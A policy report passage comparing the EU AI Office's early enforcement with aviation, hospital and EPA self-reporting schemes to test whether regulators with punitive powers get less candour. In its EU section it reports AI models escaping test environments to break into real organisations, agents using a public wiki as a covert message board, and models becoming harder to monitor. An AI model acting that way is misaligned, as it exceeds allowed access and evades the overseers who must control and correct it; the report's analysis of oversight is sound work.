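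Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press, a news and opinion site. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said when announcing the refusal in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. He was objecting to the extent of the duties, so his statement is weak evidence that Meta fears confiding in a regulator. xAI's choice is harder to reconcile with the argument that companies are less candid with regulators, because the chapter it accepted is the one that requires companies to send the Office information about dangerous capabilities.

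### A year of duties without penalties

The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that during that year the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handle risk. The Commission called these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expected them to continue or intensify once it had its powers.

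In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, recalls the Office's approach over the year as very cooperative.

Neither the companies nor the Office have published the contents of these dialogues, so it is unclear whether companies said more in them than they have since. Even with those records, the comparison would be imperfect, because everyone knew that the Office would soon be able to impose fines. The Commission has five years after a breach ends to do so, so a company that described a continuing failure in June 2026 could have faced questions about it in August.

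The year ended with a test of the reporting duty. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations during testing. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters that day that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

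The official was better placed to know, and Benifei may have meant that Parliament learned of it that way. If the official was right, two companies told a regulator about seriously embarrassing incidents shortly before it could fine them. But both were about to publish the news anyway, and the victims knew or would soon find out. We can't tell from the reports what the companies would have done with an incident they could have kept secret.

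### Mythos in London and Brussels

Anthropic's Mythos seems to be the strongest case for the candour argument. The British institute published its test results within a week of the model's announcement in April 2026. The Commission sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The difference in access may be explained by the difference in powers, since the institute couldn't punish Anthropic and the Commission would soon be able to.

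However, the Commission had no enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August, so it could neither demand the model nor impose a fine while Anthropic kept it waiting. Anthropic may have delayed because the Office would still have anything shared in May when those powers took effect. But if it feared those powers, it is odd that it agreed to give access as August approached. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had pointed out that access would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Anthropic may have agreed because it would soon have no choice.

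Before Anthropic's agreement, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was the first company to do so, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic had by then met EU officials at least four times without making a similar offer. Both companies faced the same law and the same future fines, so something else must explain at least part of the difference. One possible explanation is that Mythos was unusually dangerous and Anthropic was restricting access to it everywhere.

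It is also unclear how far the Office was the intended recipient. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which cannot fine AI companies. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so Anthropic could not assume that ENISA would keep its findings to itself. But if ENISA also had to wait, the power to fine is a poor explanation for the delay.

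Britain had other advantages. Its institute had tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It recruits from the intelligence agencies and could offer useful help with a model whose main danger was hacking. Britain also has much closer intelligence ties with the United States than the EU as a whole does. According to Pisonero Hernández, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A company might well have preferred to share a dangerous model with the British institute even if neither body could fine anyone.

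US politics also mattered. For part of June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the model's successor, so Anthropic was not entirely free to decide what Europe got. President Trump also threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law. That threat came too late to explain the delay over Mythos, but it was part of a longer dispute over European regulation of American technology companies, in which Anthropic had reasons not to appear to take Europe's side.

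The episode is therefore consistent with the candour argument but gives it little support. A more informative comparison would use a model that both bodies requested at the same time, after August 2026, under the same security conditions. ENISA's later access comes closest to this. By 10 September it was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the Commission's first weeks of enforcement. That month, the British institute was waiting for new models that the White House had asked companies to hold back.

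### The first requests

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can be fined for giving a false answer to a "simple" request, but not for ignoring it. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so on its face an AI company that ignored one of these requests could be fined.

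The Office mostly wrote to companies that were not already talking to it, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen relays. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) likewise cites Virkkunen as saying that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them. Companies could avoid a formal demand, at least for a while, by cooperating beforehand, so the Office's power to compel gave them a reason to volunteer. The simple contrast between a trusted adviser and a feared regulator leaves out this incentive.

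*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In October Virkkunen named both companies as recipients, along with several Chinese firms she did not identify, in an interview covered by Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission asked about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

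Supporters of enforcement can point out that voluntary disclosure fell short and that the Office had a remedy. Defenders of the candour argument could reply that the companies held back because they were dealing with a regulator. It is hard to choose between these explanations because nobody has published the documents or said what the companies gave the British institute about the same incidents.

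Incident reports have also caused friction. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what a company would do next. On 11 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the Office about that attack.

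The same day, Regnier told companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. In November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This is the closest the Office has publicly come to asking about an early worry, and it could ask only because others had already raised the subject.

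Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine for a general-purpose model.

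### Does the Act reach the laboratory?

The investigations would raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment, which is also discussed in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The answer matters well beyond these two companies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such an escape, while Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

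Whether the exemption applies is debatable. A model that breaks into a real company is no longer confined to the laboratory, and the provider's duty to assess systemic risk would mean little if it began only at release. But the exemption exists to let companies experiment without a regulator supervising them, and neither company intended a real-world test.

If the lawyers are right, the Office's powers are weakest over unexpected behaviour in training and tests of unreleased models, which is where companies have the most to tell it. Disclosure would remain largely voluntary, and companies would be disclosing to a body that can punish them for related failings in the finished product. If the Commission wins, it can demand more, but companies may then become more careful about what they write down during research.

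### Have the powers made companies more guarded?

The companies have said almost nothing publicly about whether the enforcement powers will change what they share. When enforcement began, OpenAI's Tom Gordon said the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the AI Act, and Google said it was dedicated to meeting the rules, according to The Next Web. Neither said whether it would share more or less, and a company that planned to share less would be unlikely to tell its regulator.

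The law firm Wilson Sonsini tells providers to prepare for formal requests by deciding who is responsible for the answers and by setting up legal review and accuracy checks. Good checks should make the answers more reliable, but legal review may also filter out the uncertain remarks that an engineer would make to a colleague at an institute. This is ordinary advice for any regulated business, and it doesn't show that AI companies have withheld anything.

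The Office's ability to check companies' answers will matter as much as its right to demand them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was already expanding the Office when its powers began.

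The Office also has a whistleblower tool through which people who work with AI providers can confidentially report suspected breaches, so it can learn of them without relying on a company's candour. An engineer may not know whether an unconfirmed worry amounts to a breach, and may stay silent for fear of losing their job. But a company thinking of concealing something now has to consider that an employee might report it.

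## What happens when safety reports go to a body that cannot punish?

The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, but American aviation has had a related arrangement since 1976. That year, the country's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), stopped collecting pilots' accounts of their own mistakes and gave the job to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. Accident investigators and hospitals also have ways to separate what people learn about failures from penalties for them.

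### Why pilots would not talk to the FAA

By the late 1960s the FAA knew that many pilots who had nearly hit another aircraft kept quiet because they had often broken a rule and feared enforcement. From January 1968 the agency promised not to take enforcement action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, and the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise to the end of 1971.

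Accounts of the results differ. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, wrote that the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year and that reports then fell dramatically. According to the 1969 circular, however, the policy was meant to run for four years. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, found instead that pilots had never shown much interest because they did not trust the promise of immunity.

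On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots and, according to Finlayson and Ims, told the FAA, but the warning never reached other airlines.

The FAA opened a broader reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive discipline for those who reported. Pilots were still reluctant to report, and many believed the agency had manipulated or left out data from its near-collision study. The main pilots' union wanted a third party to process the reports and protect their confidentiality, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that quotes the agency's chronology. The FAA then agreed to fund a NASA-run system, the Aviation Safety Reporting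 System, which opened in April 1976.

This is unusually useful evidence for the candour argument because the main change was in who received the reports. The FAA had already offered a waiver before the handover to NASA, as Reynard, who directed the NASA system, points out in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Eisenbraun found that the number of reports rose about tenfold. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, NASA received 1,464 in its first quarter, so the FAA had perhaps been getting about 50 a month.

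Supporters of the system gave Congress the tenfold figure in 1979 while trying to preserve the waiver, and Eisenbraun gives no count for the FAA's own programme. Other things also changed besides the recipient. Before NASA took over, the FAA had persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend reporting to their members, and had agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the data.

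### What NASA does with a report

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with a copy to the FAA in both cases and the names still attached.
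2. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to someone who can fix it, such as an airport manager.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. They delete identifying details and return the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip.
5. The selected reports enter a public database in coded form, and NASA destroys the originals.

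The reporter gets two protections. The first is that the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second covers violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw what happened. The agency can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

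- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The first condition can be hard to meet. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because the pilot's conduct, though not deliberate, was not "inadvertent" either.

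### How much immunity did pilots need?

The original waiver was broader and protected everyone involved in an incident if anyone reported it. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

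Pilots' and controllers' groups warned that people would stop reporting. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied to Bond that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. They settled on a narrower waiver that protects only the person who files the report, and only if their record is clean.

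Reporting does not seem to have fallen much. NASA received just over 5,000 reports a year before the change, and Finlayson and Ims (1983) put the average over the system's life at about 100 a week, which is nearly the same. Reporting held up even though controllers had filed 44.5% of the early reports and the government fired three-quarters of the controllers after a strike in 1981 (Moore 1987, *Aviation Safety*).

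Reynard concluded that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. If he was right, a firewall encourages candour more than a promise of leniency does. The FAA kept all its enforcement powers and gave up only the use of what people told NASA. In the earlier decision model, this brought q, the chance that a disclosure reaches an enforcer, close to zero. A government could in principle do the same for AI companies, whether or not its institute was part of a regulator. However, pilots in 1975 had not trusted the FAA to keep such a promise about reports in its own files. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, Linda Connell, a later director of the system, said the rules built trust by naming NASA as the recipient and not simply "a third party".

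### Has the system made flying safer?

The number of reports has grown greatly. The 1997 figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the 2025 figure from AIN (2025), an aviation news service, and the others from NASA.

| Period | Reports | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 488 |
| 1997 | About 32,000 a year | About 2,700 |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 8,990 |
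| 2020 | 65,656 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 8,841 |
| 2025, as of August | Not given | About 11,000 |

By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Some of this growth has causes other than greater candour. Reporters can now file online, and airlines forward copies of reports their staff have already made internally. The fall in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, suggests that the number of reports also depends on the amount of flying.

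In 1982 the system's advisory committee examined a sample of 353 reports and judged 97.7% of them relevant to safety. Most readers it surveyed said they could not get the information elsewhere. Three years earlier, Bond had argued instead that the FAA already knew about most of the problems, though neither he nor the committee was a neutral judge.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and the first 130 drew 108 responses. NASA also credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 rule that bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight. These are good signs that people use the information, but they do not show how many accidents the information has prevented, and Reynard conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

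Report counts are hard to interpret. Moore told Congress that a rise in reported near collisions might reflect heavier traffic, and that the figures mixed near-disasters with harmless encounters. The FAA also undercounted the near collisions that pilots had reported. It first recorded 299 for 1984, then raised the figure to 589 after finding that some reports had never reached headquarters and others had not been investigated.

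### An investigator with a subpoena

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, as well as major accidents on railways, roads and water. Unlike NASA, it can compel disclosure. Aircraft operators must notify it of an accident immediately, and a federal court can enforce its subpoenas. But it can only recommend changes, not fine an airline or ground an aircraft. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must respond within 90 days and explain any refusal.

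Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because an investigator has to be free to blame the regulator, and the FAA is part of that department.

Federal law also bars the use of any part of a board accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. This protects the board's conclusions more than the company's information. Courts admit investigators' separate factual reports, and board staff can testify about what they observed, though not about their opinions. In the earlier example of a developer's memo about biological weapons, a similar law would stop the victims' families from citing the institute's conclusions about the company, but they could still demand the memo.

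The National Transportation Safety Board usually gets help without a subpoena. It invites manufacturers and airlines to lend it technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers, and in return gives the companies early access to evidence. It can withdraw that access if a company breaks the rules. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed. An AI institute with the power to demand information could similarly offer companies early access to its findings and use that power only against those that abused the arrangement.

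Lawsuits can still distort investigations by a body that cannot punish. A study of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) by RAND, a research organisation, published around 2000, warned that companies facing very large claims have a strong interest in steering an investigation they are helping with. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, also takes part in the board's aviation investigations, so the evidence is not kept from the enforcer. The board can manage without that separation because it can compel evidence and because crashes leave wreckage and recordings. If an engineer worries about an AI model but never records the concern, investigators have no such evidence to subpoena.

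The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, but some took decades. After a collision in 1969, it called for automatic braking on trains. Congress required the technology on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The board's investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Better disclosure would not have solved this problem, since the FAA already had data on these encounters and the power to act on it. In October 2026 the Army said it would share its progress in carrying out the board's recommendations (Daleo 2026, *Army Report Highlights Failures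 Leading Up to Fatal D.C. Collision*). A month later a task group warned of remaining safety gaps and an unresolved conflict over route altitude requirements (AIN 2026, *Task Group*).

### Hospitals and the privilege for safety reports

Hospitals resemble AI companies more closely than pilots do, because they are organisations with lawyers and good reason to fear lawsuits. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and other healthcare providers report errors and near misses to a "patient safety organisation", which analyses the reports and advises on prevention. The federal health department lists the organisations that qualify, and its rules generally exclude bodies that license providers or enforce the law against them, so the recipients lack enforcement powers by design.

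The Act makes the reports and the analysis based on them privileged. Patients' lawyers cannot obtain them through discovery, journalists cannot get them with a freedom-of-information request, and licensing boards cannot use them to discipline a doctor. A judge may release them in a criminal case, but only after reviewing them privately and finding that the evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses them without permission faces a fine. The privilege does not cover patients' medical records or other documents that exist separately from the reporting system.

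This is much stronger protection than an AI company gets when it writes to an institute, and courts have disagreed about its limits:

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Department of Financial and Professional Regulation v. Walgreen Co.* (Illinois, 2012) | A state regulator could not obtain a pharmacy chain's reports of medication errors |
| *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (Kentucky, 2014) | A hospital could not withhold information that state law required it to record |
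| *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) | Patients kept their right under the state constitution to see records of harmful incidents |

In 2016 the federal health department also advised that documents created to meet another legal duty are not privileged. Hospitals that want protection therefore have to keep voluntary reports apart from compulsory records, and a report that is protected in one state may not be in another. AI companies could face the same difficulty if a legislature gave them a privilege for what they tell an institute and separately required them to report incidents. Their lawyers would have to work out which documents belonged to which system, and some companies might send the institute only what the law already required.

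The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of these hospitals found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped them prevent further incidents. Hospitals that did not take part often thought participation duplicated other work, and uncertainty about the privilege was a problem even for some that did take part. No complete count of reports exists, because the organisations do not have to pass them to the national database, which published its first results only in 2019.

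Evidence that patients are safer is weak. The inspector general estimated that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, just before the Act's full rules took effect, and 25% did in October 2018. The method changed between the two estimates, so they are hard to compare exactly. Medicine also changed a good deal in that decade, so the figures may hide some benefit from the Act, but they don't show a dramatic improvement.

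Another study by the inspector general suggests why the privilege may have had limited effects. It found in 2012 that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. For 62% of the harmful events, staff had not thought the event was something to report, a problem that promising confidentiality cannot fix. An AI engineer who sees a model behave strangely may likewise say nothing because nobody has explained which strange behavior matters. An agreed list of warning signs, such as Pistillo and Stix proposed, might help more than a legal shield.

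### How far does the comparison reach AI?

The table compares these arrangements with Britain's institute.

| Recipient | Who provides the information | Can it compel disclosure? | Main legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Mostly individuals | No | The FAA cannot use the report for enforcement, except for crimes and accidents |
| NTSB | Companies, individuals and public bodies | Yes | Damages suits cannot use the board's conclusions |
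| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and other providers | No | Reports and analysis are privileged |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI companies | No | General confidentiality rules and exemptions, but no special privilege |

Aviation gives the candour argument its best support, but the people who file aviation safety reports are in a very different position from AI companies. NASA told officials who review government paperwork that the reports it receives come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot who fears for their licence can fill in a form without asking the airline, and has a personal interest in safety because they are on board. An AI company's disclosure to an institute may need approval from lawyers and executives, who will think about rivals and investors as well as regulators.

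Pilots are also easier to protect because NASA receives 10,000 reports a month. It can remove the names, and many of the events are common enough that the other details will not identify anyone. Finlayson and Ims saw that this would be harder for nuclear power, which then had only 75 operating plants in the United States. The nuclear regulator also usually penalised the company that ran the plant, whereas the FAA usually acted against the individual pilot. Finlayson and Ims still thought a confidential system was feasible. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an account of a new ability in an unreleased model could identify its developer even without a name.

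A developer that reports a surprising new capability may reveal to competitors how far its research has got, a risk that a pilot who reports a missed altitude instruction does not face. Publishing reports without names, as NASA does, would protect the pilot but could still harm the developer. NASA also learns much of what it knows by combining many similar reports, while an institute may need to act on a single report of something nobody has seen before.

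The exclusions would also matter more for AI. The FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations. AI companies' accidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment, would fit the aviation scheme fairly well. But internal risk assessments record decisions to release a model despite a known danger. Those decisions are deliberate, so an equivalent waiver would not protect the company.

An institute could copy aviation more closely by taking confidential reports from the engineers themselves. There are thousands of them, and they see the odd results that never reach a formal assessment. But the FAA's waiver matters to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need protection against being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

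The waiver also shows how much NASA's system depends on the FAA. Without the FAA's penalties, pilots would lose one of their main reasons to file. And when NASA finds a hazard, it can only send an alert, while the FAA can change the rules for every airline. Hospitals also have licensing boards and other authorities that can act if voluntary improvement fails. Britain's institute has no such backing for general-purpose AI models. If a company told it in confidence about a serious danger and then refused to fix it, the institute could warn ministers, but no British regulator has a general power to order the company to restrict the model.

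## When do companies report their own failings to a regulator that can punish them?

NASA gets pilots to talk by keeping their reports from the agency that can punish them. Some American regulators instead ask companies to report violations directly to them, even though they can punish those companies. Between 1995 and 2020, nearly 28,000 facilities reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which inspects and fines polluters, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. Fear of punishment alone, then, is not enough to keep companies silent.

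### The EPA's offer

In the early 1990s several companies, including Coors, received heavy fines after reporting emissions they had discovered themselves. Some states responded with laws protecting companies' internal audits. The EPA thought these laws went too far, and in 1995 it offered narrower protection through its own Audit Policy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the policy's early record.

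An environmental fine normally has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it never bought. The other, the "gravity" part, is punishment. According to the EPA (2021), a company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity part. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists the conditions, which require the company to:

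- find the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check;
- find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required;
- tell the EPA within 21 days, and before the agency has announced an inspection or anyone has given notice of a lawsuit;
- correct the violation, normally within 60 days, repair any harm and take steps to prevent a recurrence;
- have no similar violation at the same facility in the past three years;
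- cooperate with the EPA.

The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger, though EHS Daily Advisor reports that the EPA had used this exclusion fewer than a dozen times by 2020. A company that found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic check still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. The EPA generally doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify.

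The EPA keeps the other part of the fine so that no company can profit by breaking the law and then confessing. If the company saved very little by breaking it, the EPA can waive that part too, according to the lawyers D'Angelo and Green (2025) in *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy*.

Pfaff and Sanchirico worked out when a company should accept the offer. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that is gravity, and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation on its own. A company that confesses pays (1 − x) × F. A company that stays silent expects to pay p × F. Confession is therefore cheaper when

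p > 1 − x.

F cancels out, so in this model a larger fine doesn't encourage companies to confess if both parts of it grow in proportion. Their incentive depends on how much of the fine the EPA forgives and how likely it is to find out about the violation.

The telephone company GTE, for example, had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. It saved $52,264 by not doing the paperwork, and the part of its fine based on the seriousness of the violations was $2.38 million. The EPA forgave 98% of the total, so confessing made sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. In another case, the company's savings made up about two-thirds of the fine. Confessing would have been cheaper there only if the chance of detection was above two-thirds, and a company that is so likely to be caught has little time left to confess.

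### What companies confessed to

GTE's disclosure about its batteries was typical of what companies reported under the policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under it between 1994 and 1999 with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, either in its own administrative proceedings or in court.

| | Disclosed under the policy | EPA's administrative cases | Court cases |
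|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to report, notify or keep records | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Violations of the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11% | 21% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The data are imperfect. Pfaff and Sanchirico had to classify the disclosed violations from paper files, and about half the fines in the ordinary cases were missing. A few huge cases also accounted for a large share of the disclosed violations, but the pattern held when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky 2006) also found that companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting rules than for more serious breaches of emissions rules or permits.

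The formula partly explains this. A company saves little by skipping a form and a lot by not installing pollution controls, so the discount takes the largest share off the fine for paperwork violations. Missing forms are probably also cheaper to find than leaks.

Private lawsuits may also affect what companies report. Many American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. A company that reports and files a missing form usually has little to fear from such suits, but admitting illegal emissions could help people who were harmed to sue it. The EPA can waive its own fine, but it can't waive the neighbours' claims, and an AI regulator would have the same problem with the families in the earlier example of a weapons memo.

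The data cannot show whether companies disclosed trivial violations to distract the EPA from worse ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned they might. The data also cannot show how many companies found serious violations, fixed them and kept quiet. For the EPA that would be a fairly good outcome, since the pollution would have stopped. An AI safety institute would lose more if companies kept quiet, because it wants warning of abilities that may soon appear in other companies' models.

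### Does fear of inspectors produce confessions?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a large data set on the Audit Policy to study which facilities used it and whether enforcement made them more likely to do so. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and an earlier working paper, *Turning Themselves In*, they found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if the authorities had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

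If fear of the regulator mainly silenced companies, as the candour argument suggests, inspections should go with fewer confessions rather than more. But regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect, and those probably have more to confess, so violations may partly explain both the inspections and the confessions. An inspection can also alert managers to problems they hadn't noticed.

Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste, 325 of which disclosed a violation in 2001. Nearly 90% of the facilities had not been inspected in five years, and these were significantly less likely to disclose. For an otherwise typical facility, at least one inspection in that period roughly doubled the chance of disclosure, from about 0.02% to 0.04%. An inspection in 2001 made no significant difference, which suggests that companies respond to how often inspectors usually come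 rather than to a single visit. Like Short and Toffel's study, Stafford's is weakened by having no direct measure of how many violations each facility had committed.

Stretesky, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. The study compared 551 companies that had used the policy with a random sample of 551 that had been caught breaking environmental laws, so every company had a violation to disclose. But inspectors had presumably caught many of the second group, so those companies would tend to have been inspected often too, which would hide any effect of inspections on the first group. An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel used a similar comparison for air pollution but looked at inspection levels across whole industries and regions. It found more disclosure where inspections were common, according to Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and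 Cleaning Up?*.

*National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes two local campaigns. In one, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest in 1996, offered them help with auditing and reduced penalties for anything they disclosed, and told them that inspectors would visit the industry in 1997. Twelve of the mills disclosed violations and paid no penalties for them.

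In Missouri, the EPA gave rock-crushing companies three months to admit that they had not tested their emissions. Forty-five did so and paid about $20,000 each on average. The EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and the last of them settled for about $400,000.

Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA and wanted to defend its approach, and neither campaign had a comparison group. The steel mills also received a workshop and auditing materials, so some may have disclosed violations because they now understood the rules. Still, more than half the mills disclosed violations, while only about one in 1,000 of all EPA-regulated facilities did in 2001. A threat with a set date and a specific offer seem to work much better than a general policy.

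The national figures suggest that few violators disclose. Inspectors visited 3% of the hazardous waste facilities in Stafford's data in 2001 and found violations at about a third of those they visited. Inspectors target the likeliest offenders, so the rate among all facilities was probably lower. If it was only a tenth as high, about 3% of facilities had a violation that year, while 0.05% disclosed one, or roughly one offender in 65. The EPA has plenty of power over the rest, but inspectors rarely visit most of them.

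### Privilege and immunity

The state laws that the EPA opposed gave companies audit privilege, immunity or, in many states, both. Audit privilege keeps a company's internal audit out of court and, in some states, away from regulators. Immunity spares the company a penalty for violations it discloses.

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of environmental managers at 988 factories. Stoner and Miller report the main results:

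| State | Factories that audited themselves | Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|
| With an audit law | 78% | 28% |
| With only an audit policy | 82% | 29% |
| With neither | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing were not statistically significant. Of the managers who knew that their state had an audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their auditing. Respondents at about 90% of factories said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors found them was a very important reason to audit.

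The EPA paid for the survey but didn't design or run it. A more serious problem is that only 41% of the factories replied, and those with something to hide may not have done so. Even in states with audit laws, 47% of the factories that did not audit said a very important reason was fear that regulators would obtain and use the results. Stoner and Miller dismissed this fear as mostly perception, since the EPA had rarely used audits that way. But perceived risk still affects what companies do, and the laws had evidently failed to reassure these managers.

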